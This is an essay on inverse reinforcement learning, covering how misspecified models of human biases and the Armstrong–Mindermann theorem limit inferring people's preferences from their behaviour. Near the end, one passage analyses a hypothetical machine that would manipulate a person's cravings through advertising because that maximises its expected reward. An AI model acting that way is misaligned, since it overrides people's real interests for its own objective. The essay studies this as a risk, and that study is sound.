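People also try to teach AI systems to act well towards others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed how they played when their choices would train an AI. They were more likely to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money, according to a summary from WashU, the researchers' university.

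An observer who relied on the training games would overestimate how much these players would normally give up for a fair split. But he might correctly infer how they want an AI to play. If he is designing the AI, that may be more useful to know, and the players' choices in ordinary games could mislead him about it.

### Recording with and without people's knowledge

Teaching is the easiest of the four effects to model, because the demonstrator wants the observer to get the right answer. The observer can also ask her whether she is giving a lesson. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teachers. A simpler robot might be easier to teach if people can predict what it will infer from their demonstrations.

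To correct for strategic behaviour, the observer needs to know what the person believes about the system. If he infers those beliefs from the same choices, he faces the same trade-off as with the closed café, because the woman who skips the cat video may dislike it or may expect that watching it would bring her too many more. He could tell her how the algorithm works, but she might not believe him, and if she does, she can steer it more effectively.

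He could also compare her usual choices with those she makes when she thinks the system isn't learning from them. In a private browsing window, someone who likes the cat video but fears being shown too many more will watch it 73% of the time, while someone who values it at −2 will still watch it only 12% of the time. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants said they used private browsing for this reason. But to make this comparison, the service would have to record what she believes is private.

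Secret recording would work similarly for self-presentation and for norms people follow in front of others, and it raises the same problem of consent. It may also be illegal in hiring. Goergen and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, an Illinois law on AI video interviews and New York City's Local Law 144, which all require organisations to be open about using AI to assess people.

An observer could instead ask for consent to record someone at random times without telling her when. Suppose the commuter agrees to let her colleagues see a recording of her arrival on one random morning in ten, and they can't otherwise see her arrive. If the approval she expects falls in proportion, it adds 0.2 to the value of cycling instead of 2. She then cycles on 31% of mornings, close to the 27% when nobody is watching, and the observer infers that the bus is worth 0.8 more to her than cycling,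 when the true figure is 1. This would work less well if she thought about being recorded every morning.

People may not return to their ordinary behaviour even after they know that the recording has stopped. WashU reports that players in the ultimatum game kept their new behaviour after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI. They may have formed a habit, or training the AI may have made them care more about fairness. In either case, an observer who treated the later games as their ordinary behaviour would miss the change.

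## How much a wrong model of the person costs

No observer will model all of these effects exactly. Whether inverse reinforcement learning is still usable depends on how wrong the observer's model of the person can be before the inferred goals become useless or misleading.

### Worse than not looking

Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, so they knew the true reward functions. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward. Each of the three rewards could take four values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so the observer's errors can't be due to approximation.

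The observer's score is his log loss, the negative natural log of the probability he ends up giving to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who ignores the behaviour and gives all 64 reward functions equal probability scores 4.16. An observer whom the behaviour misleads into giving the true one a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

An observer who treats a biased person as merely noisy can end up with a worse estimate of the person's goals than the prior. Chan and colleagues found this in simulations where they gave each person one bias, using their modified Bellman equations, while the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model also made the observer's inferences worse by far more than they varied between biases when the observer modelled each bias correctly.

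In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further off. An observer infers that the larger reward is worth little more to her than the small one.

The model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In many cases, an observer who knew which bias the person had but not how strong it was did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. As long as the observer knew that the person was short-sighted, he could even mistake the kind of short-sightedness and still do better than with the Boltzmann model. He could think she discounted steeply when she actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or the other way round.

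### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tested except loss aversion had at least one setting that gave the observer a lower log loss than rational behaviour, provided the observer knew the bias and its strength. They had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. After 30 steps, the most informative people were strong optimists (ω = 3.16), followed by people with n = 0.1 in the formula for the illusion of control, who underestimate their control and think a 90% chance is about 55%. These were the best settings for each bias, and many others, especially the extreme ones, made inference harder.

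The explanation is that rational people with different goals often do the same thing. Chan and colleagues measure this with *mutual information*:

I(R; policy) = H(R) − H(R | policy)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before he sees any behaviour, and H(R | policy) is the uncertainty that remains once he knows the person's whole policy. If every reward function leads to the same policy, the two are equal and he learns nothing. If each leads to a different policy, H(R | policy) is zero and he can learn the reward function exactly.

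Suppose cycling is worth 1, 2 or 3 more to a commuter than the bus. A rational commuter cycles every morning in all three cases. A Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 cycles on 73%, 88% or 95% of mornings, so an observer who knows β can eventually tell which case it is. Chan and colleagues prove that there can be any number of reward functions under which a rational person's policy is the same but a Boltzmann person's policy is different for each. Loss aversion may be the exception because a loss-averse person behaves like a rational person with a different reward function.

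In another simulation, a driver wanted to merge into a lane containing two slower cars. The observer had to infer which of four weights she put on keeping up her speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between the cars whatever the weight. When she planned three or five steps ahead, she merged if the weight was low, but if it was high enough she went off the road to overtake the front car.

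| Steps she plans ahead | Log loss (1.39 with no data) | Similarity of fitted to true reward function | Quality of the resulting driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The last two columns come from a second method, which computes a single best guess. A similarity of 1 means the fitted weights have the right proportions, and a driving quality of 1 means the trajectory is the best possible. The observer learned almost nothing about the speed weight from the driver who planned furthest ahead, and the second method's guess for that driver was badly wrong. But a car that followed this guess drove fairly well in the same scene, so good driving there was not evidence that the reward function was correct.

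The observer knew the driver's planning horizon exactly, and the second method began its search at the true weights, so these results show what is possible under favourable conditions. Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from someone's biases requires a precise model of that person. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though it could be dangerous for drivers to practise this on a real road.

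### What it means for a model to be robust

Simulations cover only the biases that somebody thought to simulate. Skalse and Abate instead asked in 2023 which errors a model can tolerate whatever the person's reward function is. As before, f is the planner that the observer assumes and g is the person's real planner. They call f robust to g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.
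2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are different.

The sign ≡ means that two reward functions are close enough for the observer's purposes. Condition 1, the main one, requires any reward function that explains the behaviour under the wrong model to be close enough to the true one. Condition 2 requires the same when the model is right. Condition 3 requires the behaviour to be possible under the observer's model, and condition 4 requires that model to be wrong.

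Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether an inferred reward function is close enough to the true one. The weaker standard requires the two functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
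| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Those where the model would produce her policy from some reward function with the same best policies | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Suppose a commuter values cycling at 2, the tram at 1 and the bus at 0. She cycles on 80% of mornings and picks the tram or the bus on 10% each. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers that cycling is worth 2.08 more than either alternative, and that the tram and the bus are equally good. An assistant using this reward function would correctly get out her bicycle. But if the bicycle had a flat tyre, the assistant would have no reason to choose the tram over the bus, even though she prefers the tram.

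The weaker standard is fairly easy for the Boltzmann model to meet. The woman who turned left out of habit on 30% of mornings still turned right on most of them, so an observer would correctly infer which turn she prefers and misjudge only how strongly she prefers it. The standard doesn't cover the commuter who overestimates the ride and takes the bus on 90% of mornings, because her most common action isn't her best one. Many of the departures in earlier sections can have this effect.

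A wrong β only rescales the rewards, so it doesn't change their ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition, for a related model, that the rescaled values must still lie within the range the observer considers.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition function, even under the weaker standard. They prove this for nearly any plausible model of behaviour. The reason is that some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour only because they cancel exactly. One such change, called *potential shaping*, is

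R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state any number at all. For example, suppose an observer adds a penalty of 900 for an evening of exercises and a bonus of 1,000 the next day, whatever the student does then. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is worth 900 in advance, so the two cancel and no record of her behaviour can rule them out. But if her true discount factor is 0.89, the bonus is worth only 890 in advance, and the addition makes every evening of exercises 10 worse. An assistant that planned with the right factor and this reward function could keep her from exercises she wants to do.

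Errors about the transition function work similarly. Suppose the bus is on time 80% of the time, and a commuter values a punctual bus at 1, a late one at 0 and cycling at 1. The bus is then worth 0.8 to her, so she prefers cycling. An observer who thinks the bus is on time 90% of the time can explain her behaviour equally well by assuming that she values a punctual bus at 0.89 and a late one at 0, or a punctual bus at 0 and a late one at 8. At the true rate of 80%, the second pair of values makes the bus worth 1.6, so an assistant using them would tell her to take the bus.

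A sensible prior would give both of these reward functions very little weight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm.

Their 2023 results also treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a trivial mistake counts the same as a disaster. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how large the mistake is:

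d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s(R) is the reward function R with the parts that never affect the ranking of policies removed and the rest rescaled to a standard size. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. For the commuter with three ways to travel, the distance between the true and inferred reward functions is 0.26. The ordinary distance between the raw rewards would be misleading, because multiplying every reward in one function by 100 would make that distance large without changing any decision.

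A model is now ε-robust if conditions 1 and 2 hold with "at a distance of at most ε" in place of "equivalent". Skalse and Abate show that, for ε below 0.5, the inferred reward function then differs from the true one, apart from harmless changes, by at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times the true function's size, or about 20% at ε = 0.1. They conclude from the new analysis that inference is still highly sensitive to errors in the model, because very mild ones can lead to very large errors in the reward function.

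### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they began with a worst case of their own. They measure the error in a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts:

D = Σ π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)]

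where π is her policy, π̃ is the model's prediction, and the sum runs over her actions. If she cycles on 80% of mornings and the model predicts 73%, D is about 0.013.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person leads to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose someone is setting a thermostat dial that runs from 0 to 1. She wants a low setting but wildly overrates a tiny sliver of the dial next to 1. The sliver can be so narrow that she hardly ever chooses it, so a model that omits this quirk describes her almost perfectly. But an observer who has only seen her choose a setting inside the sliver will infer that she wants the highest one. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, such a person exists for any model, any record and any size of model error, however small. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible, even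 though the recorded actions are her most likely ones.

They consider such people unlikely, since the quirk would have to occur in exactly the situations that were recorded. They rule out these cases by assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error.

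The condition excludes actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example in which going up is the best move if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. An observer who sees someone go up could explain it by a reward in either range, and a small error in his model of the person could make him choose the wrong one.

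Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be loose. In a two-option Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the bend is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. If the difference in value between the options can be up to 3 in either direction, c is 0.045, and a divergence of 0.013 allows an error of up to 0.75. If it can be up to 6, the same divergence allows an error of up to 3.2. The guarantee is looser over the wider range because people who nearly always choose the same option reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

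Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.89 and an assumed factor of 0.9, the bound is 3.6. That is four times the divergence for the commuter who takes the bus on 90% of mornings when the model predicts 27%, so the bound does not rule out a large divergence from an error of 0.01 in the discount factor.

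Their experimental results are more encouraging than the bounds. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Some of these simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In another set of simulations, using Lunar Lander, the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from the behaviour of pilots who misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning. In every case, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward.

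Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the program that imitated real players. As they did, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin it.

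This is one of the few tests with real people in which the researchers knew the true goal, because they had set it. But they improved the model by blending in the right answer, which a psychologist refining a theory of how people play doesn't have. The psychologist may correct one mistake while introducing another.

### Why both conclusions can be right

The pessimistic and optimistic results rest on different assumptions about what the observer already knows. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with penalties of 900 and bonuses of 1,000 that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function best fits the person's behaviour, and their experiments had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. If an observer knows that a player wants to land on a pad and only has to find out where it is, the observer can't explain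 her crashes with strange rewards.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward function. They also point out that Hong and colleagues measure error by ordinary distance and don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues list most of these limits themselves and warn that anyone who relies on their bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

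Chan and colleagues' result is consistent with both. Their observer did badly because his model was very wrong, and a guarantee that error in the inferred reward is proportionate to error in the model still allows the reward to be very wrong when the model is.

I would therefore trust an approximate model most when the task is narrow, the observer already knows nearly everything about the goal, and the person usually takes her best action. The evidence gives much less support for using one to discover what somebody wants from life.

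### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Another response is to stop assuming a particular planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the observer only for an upper limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward function R stays in consideration if, for every demonstrator k,

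(best possible total under R) − (k's total under R) ≤ εₖ

The method returns the set of all reward functions that pass this test, called the *feasible reward set*. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one so that the limits have a fixed scale.

Suppose cycling is worth 0.6 to the commuter and the bus 0.4. She takes the bus on 90% of mornings, so on average she falls short of her best option by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the observer assumes she falls short by at most 0.2, the feasible set contains every reward function that values cycling at 0.61 or less. This includes the true one, but also every possible preference for the bus. If he assumes at most 0.1, the set stops at 0.56 and excludes the true value. Now suppose a friend with the same preferences cycles on 90% of mornings, and the observer assumes she falls short by at most 0.05. He can then rule out values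 below 0.47. Combined with the limit of 0.2 for the commuter, this places the value of cycling between 0.47 and 0.61.

Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks towards the right answer if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour. It can also do so when none of them performs well, as long as they cover enough situations between them. This second result requires, for each wrong reward function, a demonstrator whose behaviour rules it out and whose limit is nearly exact. A generous limit is safe but may rule out very few reward functions.

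They tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut and otherwise walked the long way. They measured how far the truly best route fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward function, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum-entropy method, a close relative of the Boltzmann approach, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to places people often visit, and these people spent most of their time on detours.

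Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools, with demonstrators who each knew how to use one. They checked how often the resulting scores favoured a correct answer over an answer with at most one mistake. Scores from their method did so 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

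The feasible set usually still contains many reward functions, including one that gives everything the same reward. Kim and colleagues choose the one that scores the demonstrators' behaviour furthest above a baseline behaviour that the observer knows or assumes to be much worse. They also assume that all the demonstrators share a goal.

The limits are harder to obtain. When nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the results perform. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where anyone can check an answer. But to set limits for the commuter, the observer would have to say how far she falls short of what she wants before he knows what she wants.

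## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

The observer has to know which of the commuter's bus rides are mistakes before he can say how far she falls short of what she wants. He may not be able to learn this however long he watches her. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored this difficulty with a thought experiment called the *easy goal inference problem*. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and he has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open, and that it would be hard even for simple decisions in a toy world.

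The table would fill many of the gaps in ordinary records. It lists what the commuter would do if she learned how short the ride is, if her office moved or if nobody were watching, and how she would answer any question. But it doesn't show which of her choices are mistakes. A machine that reproduced the table perfectly would take the bus exactly as often as she does, even if that is a mistake.

To serve her better than she serves herself, the machine must follow the table in some places and depart from it in others, and the error model determines where. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers can't choose an error model in the usual way, by checking which one predicts best, because a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes her mistakes. He accepts simple error models for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts they would work for designing a city or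 running a company.

### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows why knowing a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate her mistakes from her preferences. For example, a commuter cycles on dry mornings and catches the bus on wet ones. This is her policy π, and the observer knows it completely. He needs to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

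One such pair uses a reward function that gives her 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, then produces her policy. The observer can also reverse both parts, so that she gets −1 for what she does and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Or he can use a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

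| Planner | Reward on dry mornings (bicycle, bus) | Reward on wet mornings (bicycle, bus) | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Cycles when dry, bus when wet |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Cycles when dry, bus when wet |
| Ignores the reward | Anything | Anything | Cycles when dry, bus when wet |

The last row proves the theorem. For any reward function, even one that rewards arriving soaked, some planner would produce the observed policy from it, so her behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

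They call these pairs *degenerate*, but plausible explanations have the same problem. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p combined with −R produces the same behaviour as p combined with R. Suppose the commuter wants to arrive dry and on time but sometimes misjudges the weather. Her behaviour would be the same if she wanted to arrive wet and late but usually chose actions that defeated that goal.

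Bayes' rule doesn't help unless the observer already has a view about planners. The probability of her policy under a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over every possible planner. With two kinds of morning and two vehicles there are four possible policies. If the observer is considering three reward functions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners, since a planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function. For any given reward function, 16 of the 64 planners produce her policy. An observer who thinks all 64 equally likely gives her policy a probability of one quarter under every reward function, so he ends up with the probabilities he started with.

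Watching her in more environments doesn't separate her mistakes from her preferences either. Cao and colleagues could narrow down a reward function by comparing environments because they assumed the right planner. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce whatever she does in each new environment, so her behaviour is consistent with any reward function.

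The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from research on corrupted reward signals, which shows that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible. If an assistant must choose once between the bicycle and the bus, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, its regret could be as high as 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method has a better worst case.

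Even when the planner is fixed, one uninformative reward function always fits. Rawat and Rust give an example for the standard model, in which people choose by the Boltzmann formula and allow for their own future randomness. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model reproduces any behaviour perfectly. For the woman who cycles on 80% of mornings and takes the tram or the bus on 10% each, the rewards would be −0.22, −2.30 and −2.30. This reward function only restates her policy, so ruling it out requires further restrictions.

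### Why simplicity doesn't pick the sensible explanation

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The commuter's perverse double sounds more complicated than the commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

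They first show that no planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to a program that outputs both makes it output her policy. A program for a degenerate pair needs only the policy and another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward". If the simplest pair takes a million bits and each instruction takes 50, the simplest degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

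The argument assumes a programming language in which those instructions are short. Someone could design a language that uses the single symbol 0 for the sensible pair and very long descriptions for all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The degenerate pairs could be nearly the simplest and still be far less probable than the sensible pair, if the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate her behaviour. A simplicity prior typically halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so 100 extra bits would divide it by 2¹⁰⁰. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the sensible pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

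One of these arguments is that a sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include such details, while the degenerate pairs make her equally rational or irrational everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about which decisions are rational, and even change their own minds, so choosing one account seems to require information beyond her behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long sought a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

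These arguments make the conjecture plausible but are far from proving it. A description of someone's biases may be long, but so is a description of everything she would do, and the shortest program that generates her behaviour may include those biases. Physicists haven't found a complete theory of physics either, and few people conclude that no simple one exists. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the argument in terms of entropy, H(R, p) > H(π), meaning that we are more uncertain about the planner and reward function together than about the policy. But this inequality holds whenever several pairs produce the same policy, so it doesn't show that the sensible pair needs a longer program than a degenerate one.

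Even if the conjecture is false, the perverse double, who has the opposite reward function and always picks the action it values least, remains a problem. An instruction to pick the lowest-valued action is about as short as one to pick the highest, and reversing a reward function takes little more than a minus sign. The two explanations are therefore about equally simple, so simplicity can't give the observer much confidence about whether the person wants to arrive dry or wet.

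Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that also counts running time wouldn't penalise the planner that ignores rewards, which runs as fast as the policy itself, though it might penalise the greedy planner, which has to work out what she would do once for every action it considers. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still combine them, using one for half of the situations and another for the rest. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it doesn't clearly extend to every method machine learning uses to favour simple models.

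### The smoker

It is implausible that the commuter wants to get soaked, but the observer can face the same problem when both explanations are reasonable. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would carry on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed.

Bob may value smoking. He may enjoy the taste and the breaks with colleagues, know the risks, and think the pleasure is worth some years of life. People make similar trades when they climb mountains. If so, he refuses the treatment because he doesn't want to stop, and an assistant that hid his cigarettes would be imposing someone else's values on him.

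The smoker may instead be addicted to something he doesn't value. He might refuse the treatment because he is in denial about the harm, or because he is sure he would start again anyway. An assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments would then be feeding a habit he would be better off without. Steinhardt and Evans say it isn't paternalism to avoid doing this, but that depends on this second reading being right.

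On the first reading, smoking is worth 2 more to Bob than not smoking. On the second, not smoking is worth 1 more to him, but his craving adds 3 in favour of smoking. With β = 1, he accepts a cigarette 88% of the time on both readings, and 73% of the time on both if a price rise makes each cigarette worth 1 less to him.

The observer might try to separate the two readings by checking what Bob would do if a stay in hospital removed his craving. Suppose he would then accept a cigarette only 27% of the time, as the second reading predicts. A supporter of the first reading can reply that the hospital stay changed what he wants. The two sides would still disagree about whether to offer him a cigarette, even though they agree about everything he would do.

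Armstrong reduces this dispute to a machine with a short program. The machine presses one button until someone outside flips a switch, then presses a second button until someone flips the switch again. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides that preference, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it wants. The whole program doesn't determine which description is right. Similarly, Bob's first cigarette could have overridden his preferences, let him discover a pleasure he had been denying himself, or given him a new preference.

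Whether behaviour reflects a mistake or a preference matters more if the machine can change that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can do this, for instance through manipulative advertising. Suppose that leaving Bob alone is worth 10 to him, and that the machine could make him crave a gadget. The machine assigns a 5% chance to him then truly valuing the gadget, at 1,000, and a 95% chance to it being worthless to him. The expected value of manipulating him is 50, which is more than 10, so a machine that maximises expected reward would manipulate him. He would buy the gadget in either case, so his purchases would not show whether he truly valued it.

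### Whether modest constraints are enough

One reply is that the observer doesn't have to consider every conceivable planner. A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The reversed reward function implies that he wanted to stab himself, and he thought this was enough reason to discard it. A few tests like this would remove a large share of the absurd reward functions.

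Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but argued that a great many wrong ones would remain, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right one by hand. The commenter objected that each test rules out far more than one. That seems right, but the sandwich alone rules out none. It counts against the reversed reward function only if we assume that people don't usually do what they most want to avoid.

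Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption *normative*. It concerns which rewards people are likely to have, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and it favours some of the pairs that fit the behaviour over others. Observation alone can't establish it, because all of those pairs predict the same observations. The Boltzmann formula is also a normative assumption when an observer uses it to infer what someone wants, because the observer then takes that person's most frequent choice to be their best one.

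The assumptions that nearly everyone accepts don't settle the difficult cases. Suppose we assume only that people get much more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This rules out the perverse double, but Bob fits the assumption whether his smoking is a preference or a mistake, because he also holds down a job, feeds himself and sees his friends. If we assumed that his most frequent choice is his best one, we would conclude that he prefers to smoke, but anyone who thinks he is addicted will reject that assumption.

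Another commenter suggested also requiring the planner to run quickly, then noticed that such rules tend to pick out things people pursue as a means to something else. An observer might conclude that people want money for its own sake. A reply raised a worse possibility. If people were unwittingly making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a machine that assumed people do better than random might infer that they wanted that future.

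Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows what one such constraint achieves for the comparisons used to train chatbots. In his model, an annotator chooses between answers A and B according to

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

where η is a default pull towards A, such as a liking for its format, and β now measures how much attention she pays to this comparison. Take the annotators who pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.85. They might value the wrong answer 0.85 more, with β = 1 and no default. Or they might value the right answer 3 more, pay little attention (β = 0.5), and have a default pull of 2.35 towards confidence. Xing proves that when defaults and attention can take any value, every assignment of values to the answers fits the data. More comparisons, a larger reward model or a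 Bayesian prior over rewards can't by themselves fix this.

If the observer assumes that there are no defaults, he must conclude that the annotators value the wrong answer more. He still can't tell how much more, because their choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. If confidence really does sway annotators, he also has their preference backwards. Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more but are less likely to be true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann assumption behind their own guarantees ignores people's limited abilities.

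*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that work on imperfect demonstrators usually treats their mistakes as exploration or learning, and assumes that more data will clear them up. The paper first examines whether a user's bias can be identified from behaviour at all.

### How a short assumption can select a complicated reward

Even given the theorem, the observer can infer human values without first describing them in full, because he can work out the details from behaviour and a short normative assumption. Suppose a woman's favourite restaurant has 1,000 dishes, so her reward function needs 1,000 numbers. The observer assumes that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 when she isn't in a hurry. This assumption takes one sentence to state, but combined with the complete table of her behaviour, it determines all 1,000 numbers, apart from a constant added to all of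 them.

The assumption that her choices in a hurry reveal what she really likes is equally short, but it would give a different 1,000 numbers. So a short normative assumption isn't necessarily a good one.

A normative assumption can also use information that behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against a man called Bob. She has three kings and two tens, and loses only if he has the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, because his confidence suggests he has the tens.

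Now suppose that Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call in this hand, but a reader of the code can tell which one has the goal of winning. This inference assumes that a program's goal is whatever its final comparison favours, an assumption that takes one line to state even if the program has millions of lines.

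This works only if the variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability. A human brain has no such labels, so researchers would have to work out what its parts represent before they could usefully apply the same assumption to a person.

### What people's agreement shows

People can't look inside one another's minds, yet they often agree about what somebody wants and when she is making a mistake. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later post by Armstrong, uses the poker game to explain how. We expect to learn whether Alice wants money or Bob from how she responds to his flirting, what she confesses to her friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But an Alice who wants Bob could behave, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants money, and we dismiss that possibility because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

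On this account, people agree because they share normative assumptions, for instance that being drunk impairs judgement, so their agreement doesn't refute the theorem. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could extract the assumptions people already use and build them into a machine, without having to justify each one from first principles.

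A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that extracting these assumptions from people is no easier than extracting their preferences, because behaviour identifies neither. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but thought it could be done by looking inside the brain. People form mental models of situations and label some outcomes in them as better than others, and preferences could be constructed from those labels. The commenter replied that neuroscience can't yet do this, and that researchers would still have to decide which labels count. For example, when a woman imagines what her brother wants, her brain contains his likes and dislikes as well as her own.

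People also agree only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases. Shared judgement may be enough for a machine to infer that a drunk man who steps into the road doesn't want to be run over. It is much less helpful with Bob, since people disagree about smokers, and those who agree may share the same prejudice.

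### When there may be no true preference

Christiano suspects that a complete science of the mind wouldn't tell us what a person really wants, and might show that the question was badly defined. He writes that if the brain is optimising anything, it is probably something like reproductive success, which nobody hopes a machine will pursue for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all, because people hold values that they can't measure on one scale, and they construct some preferences only when they have to choose. If Bob has never weighed the pleasure of smoking against seeing his grandchildren grow up, his answer might depend on which of the two somebody mentioned first.

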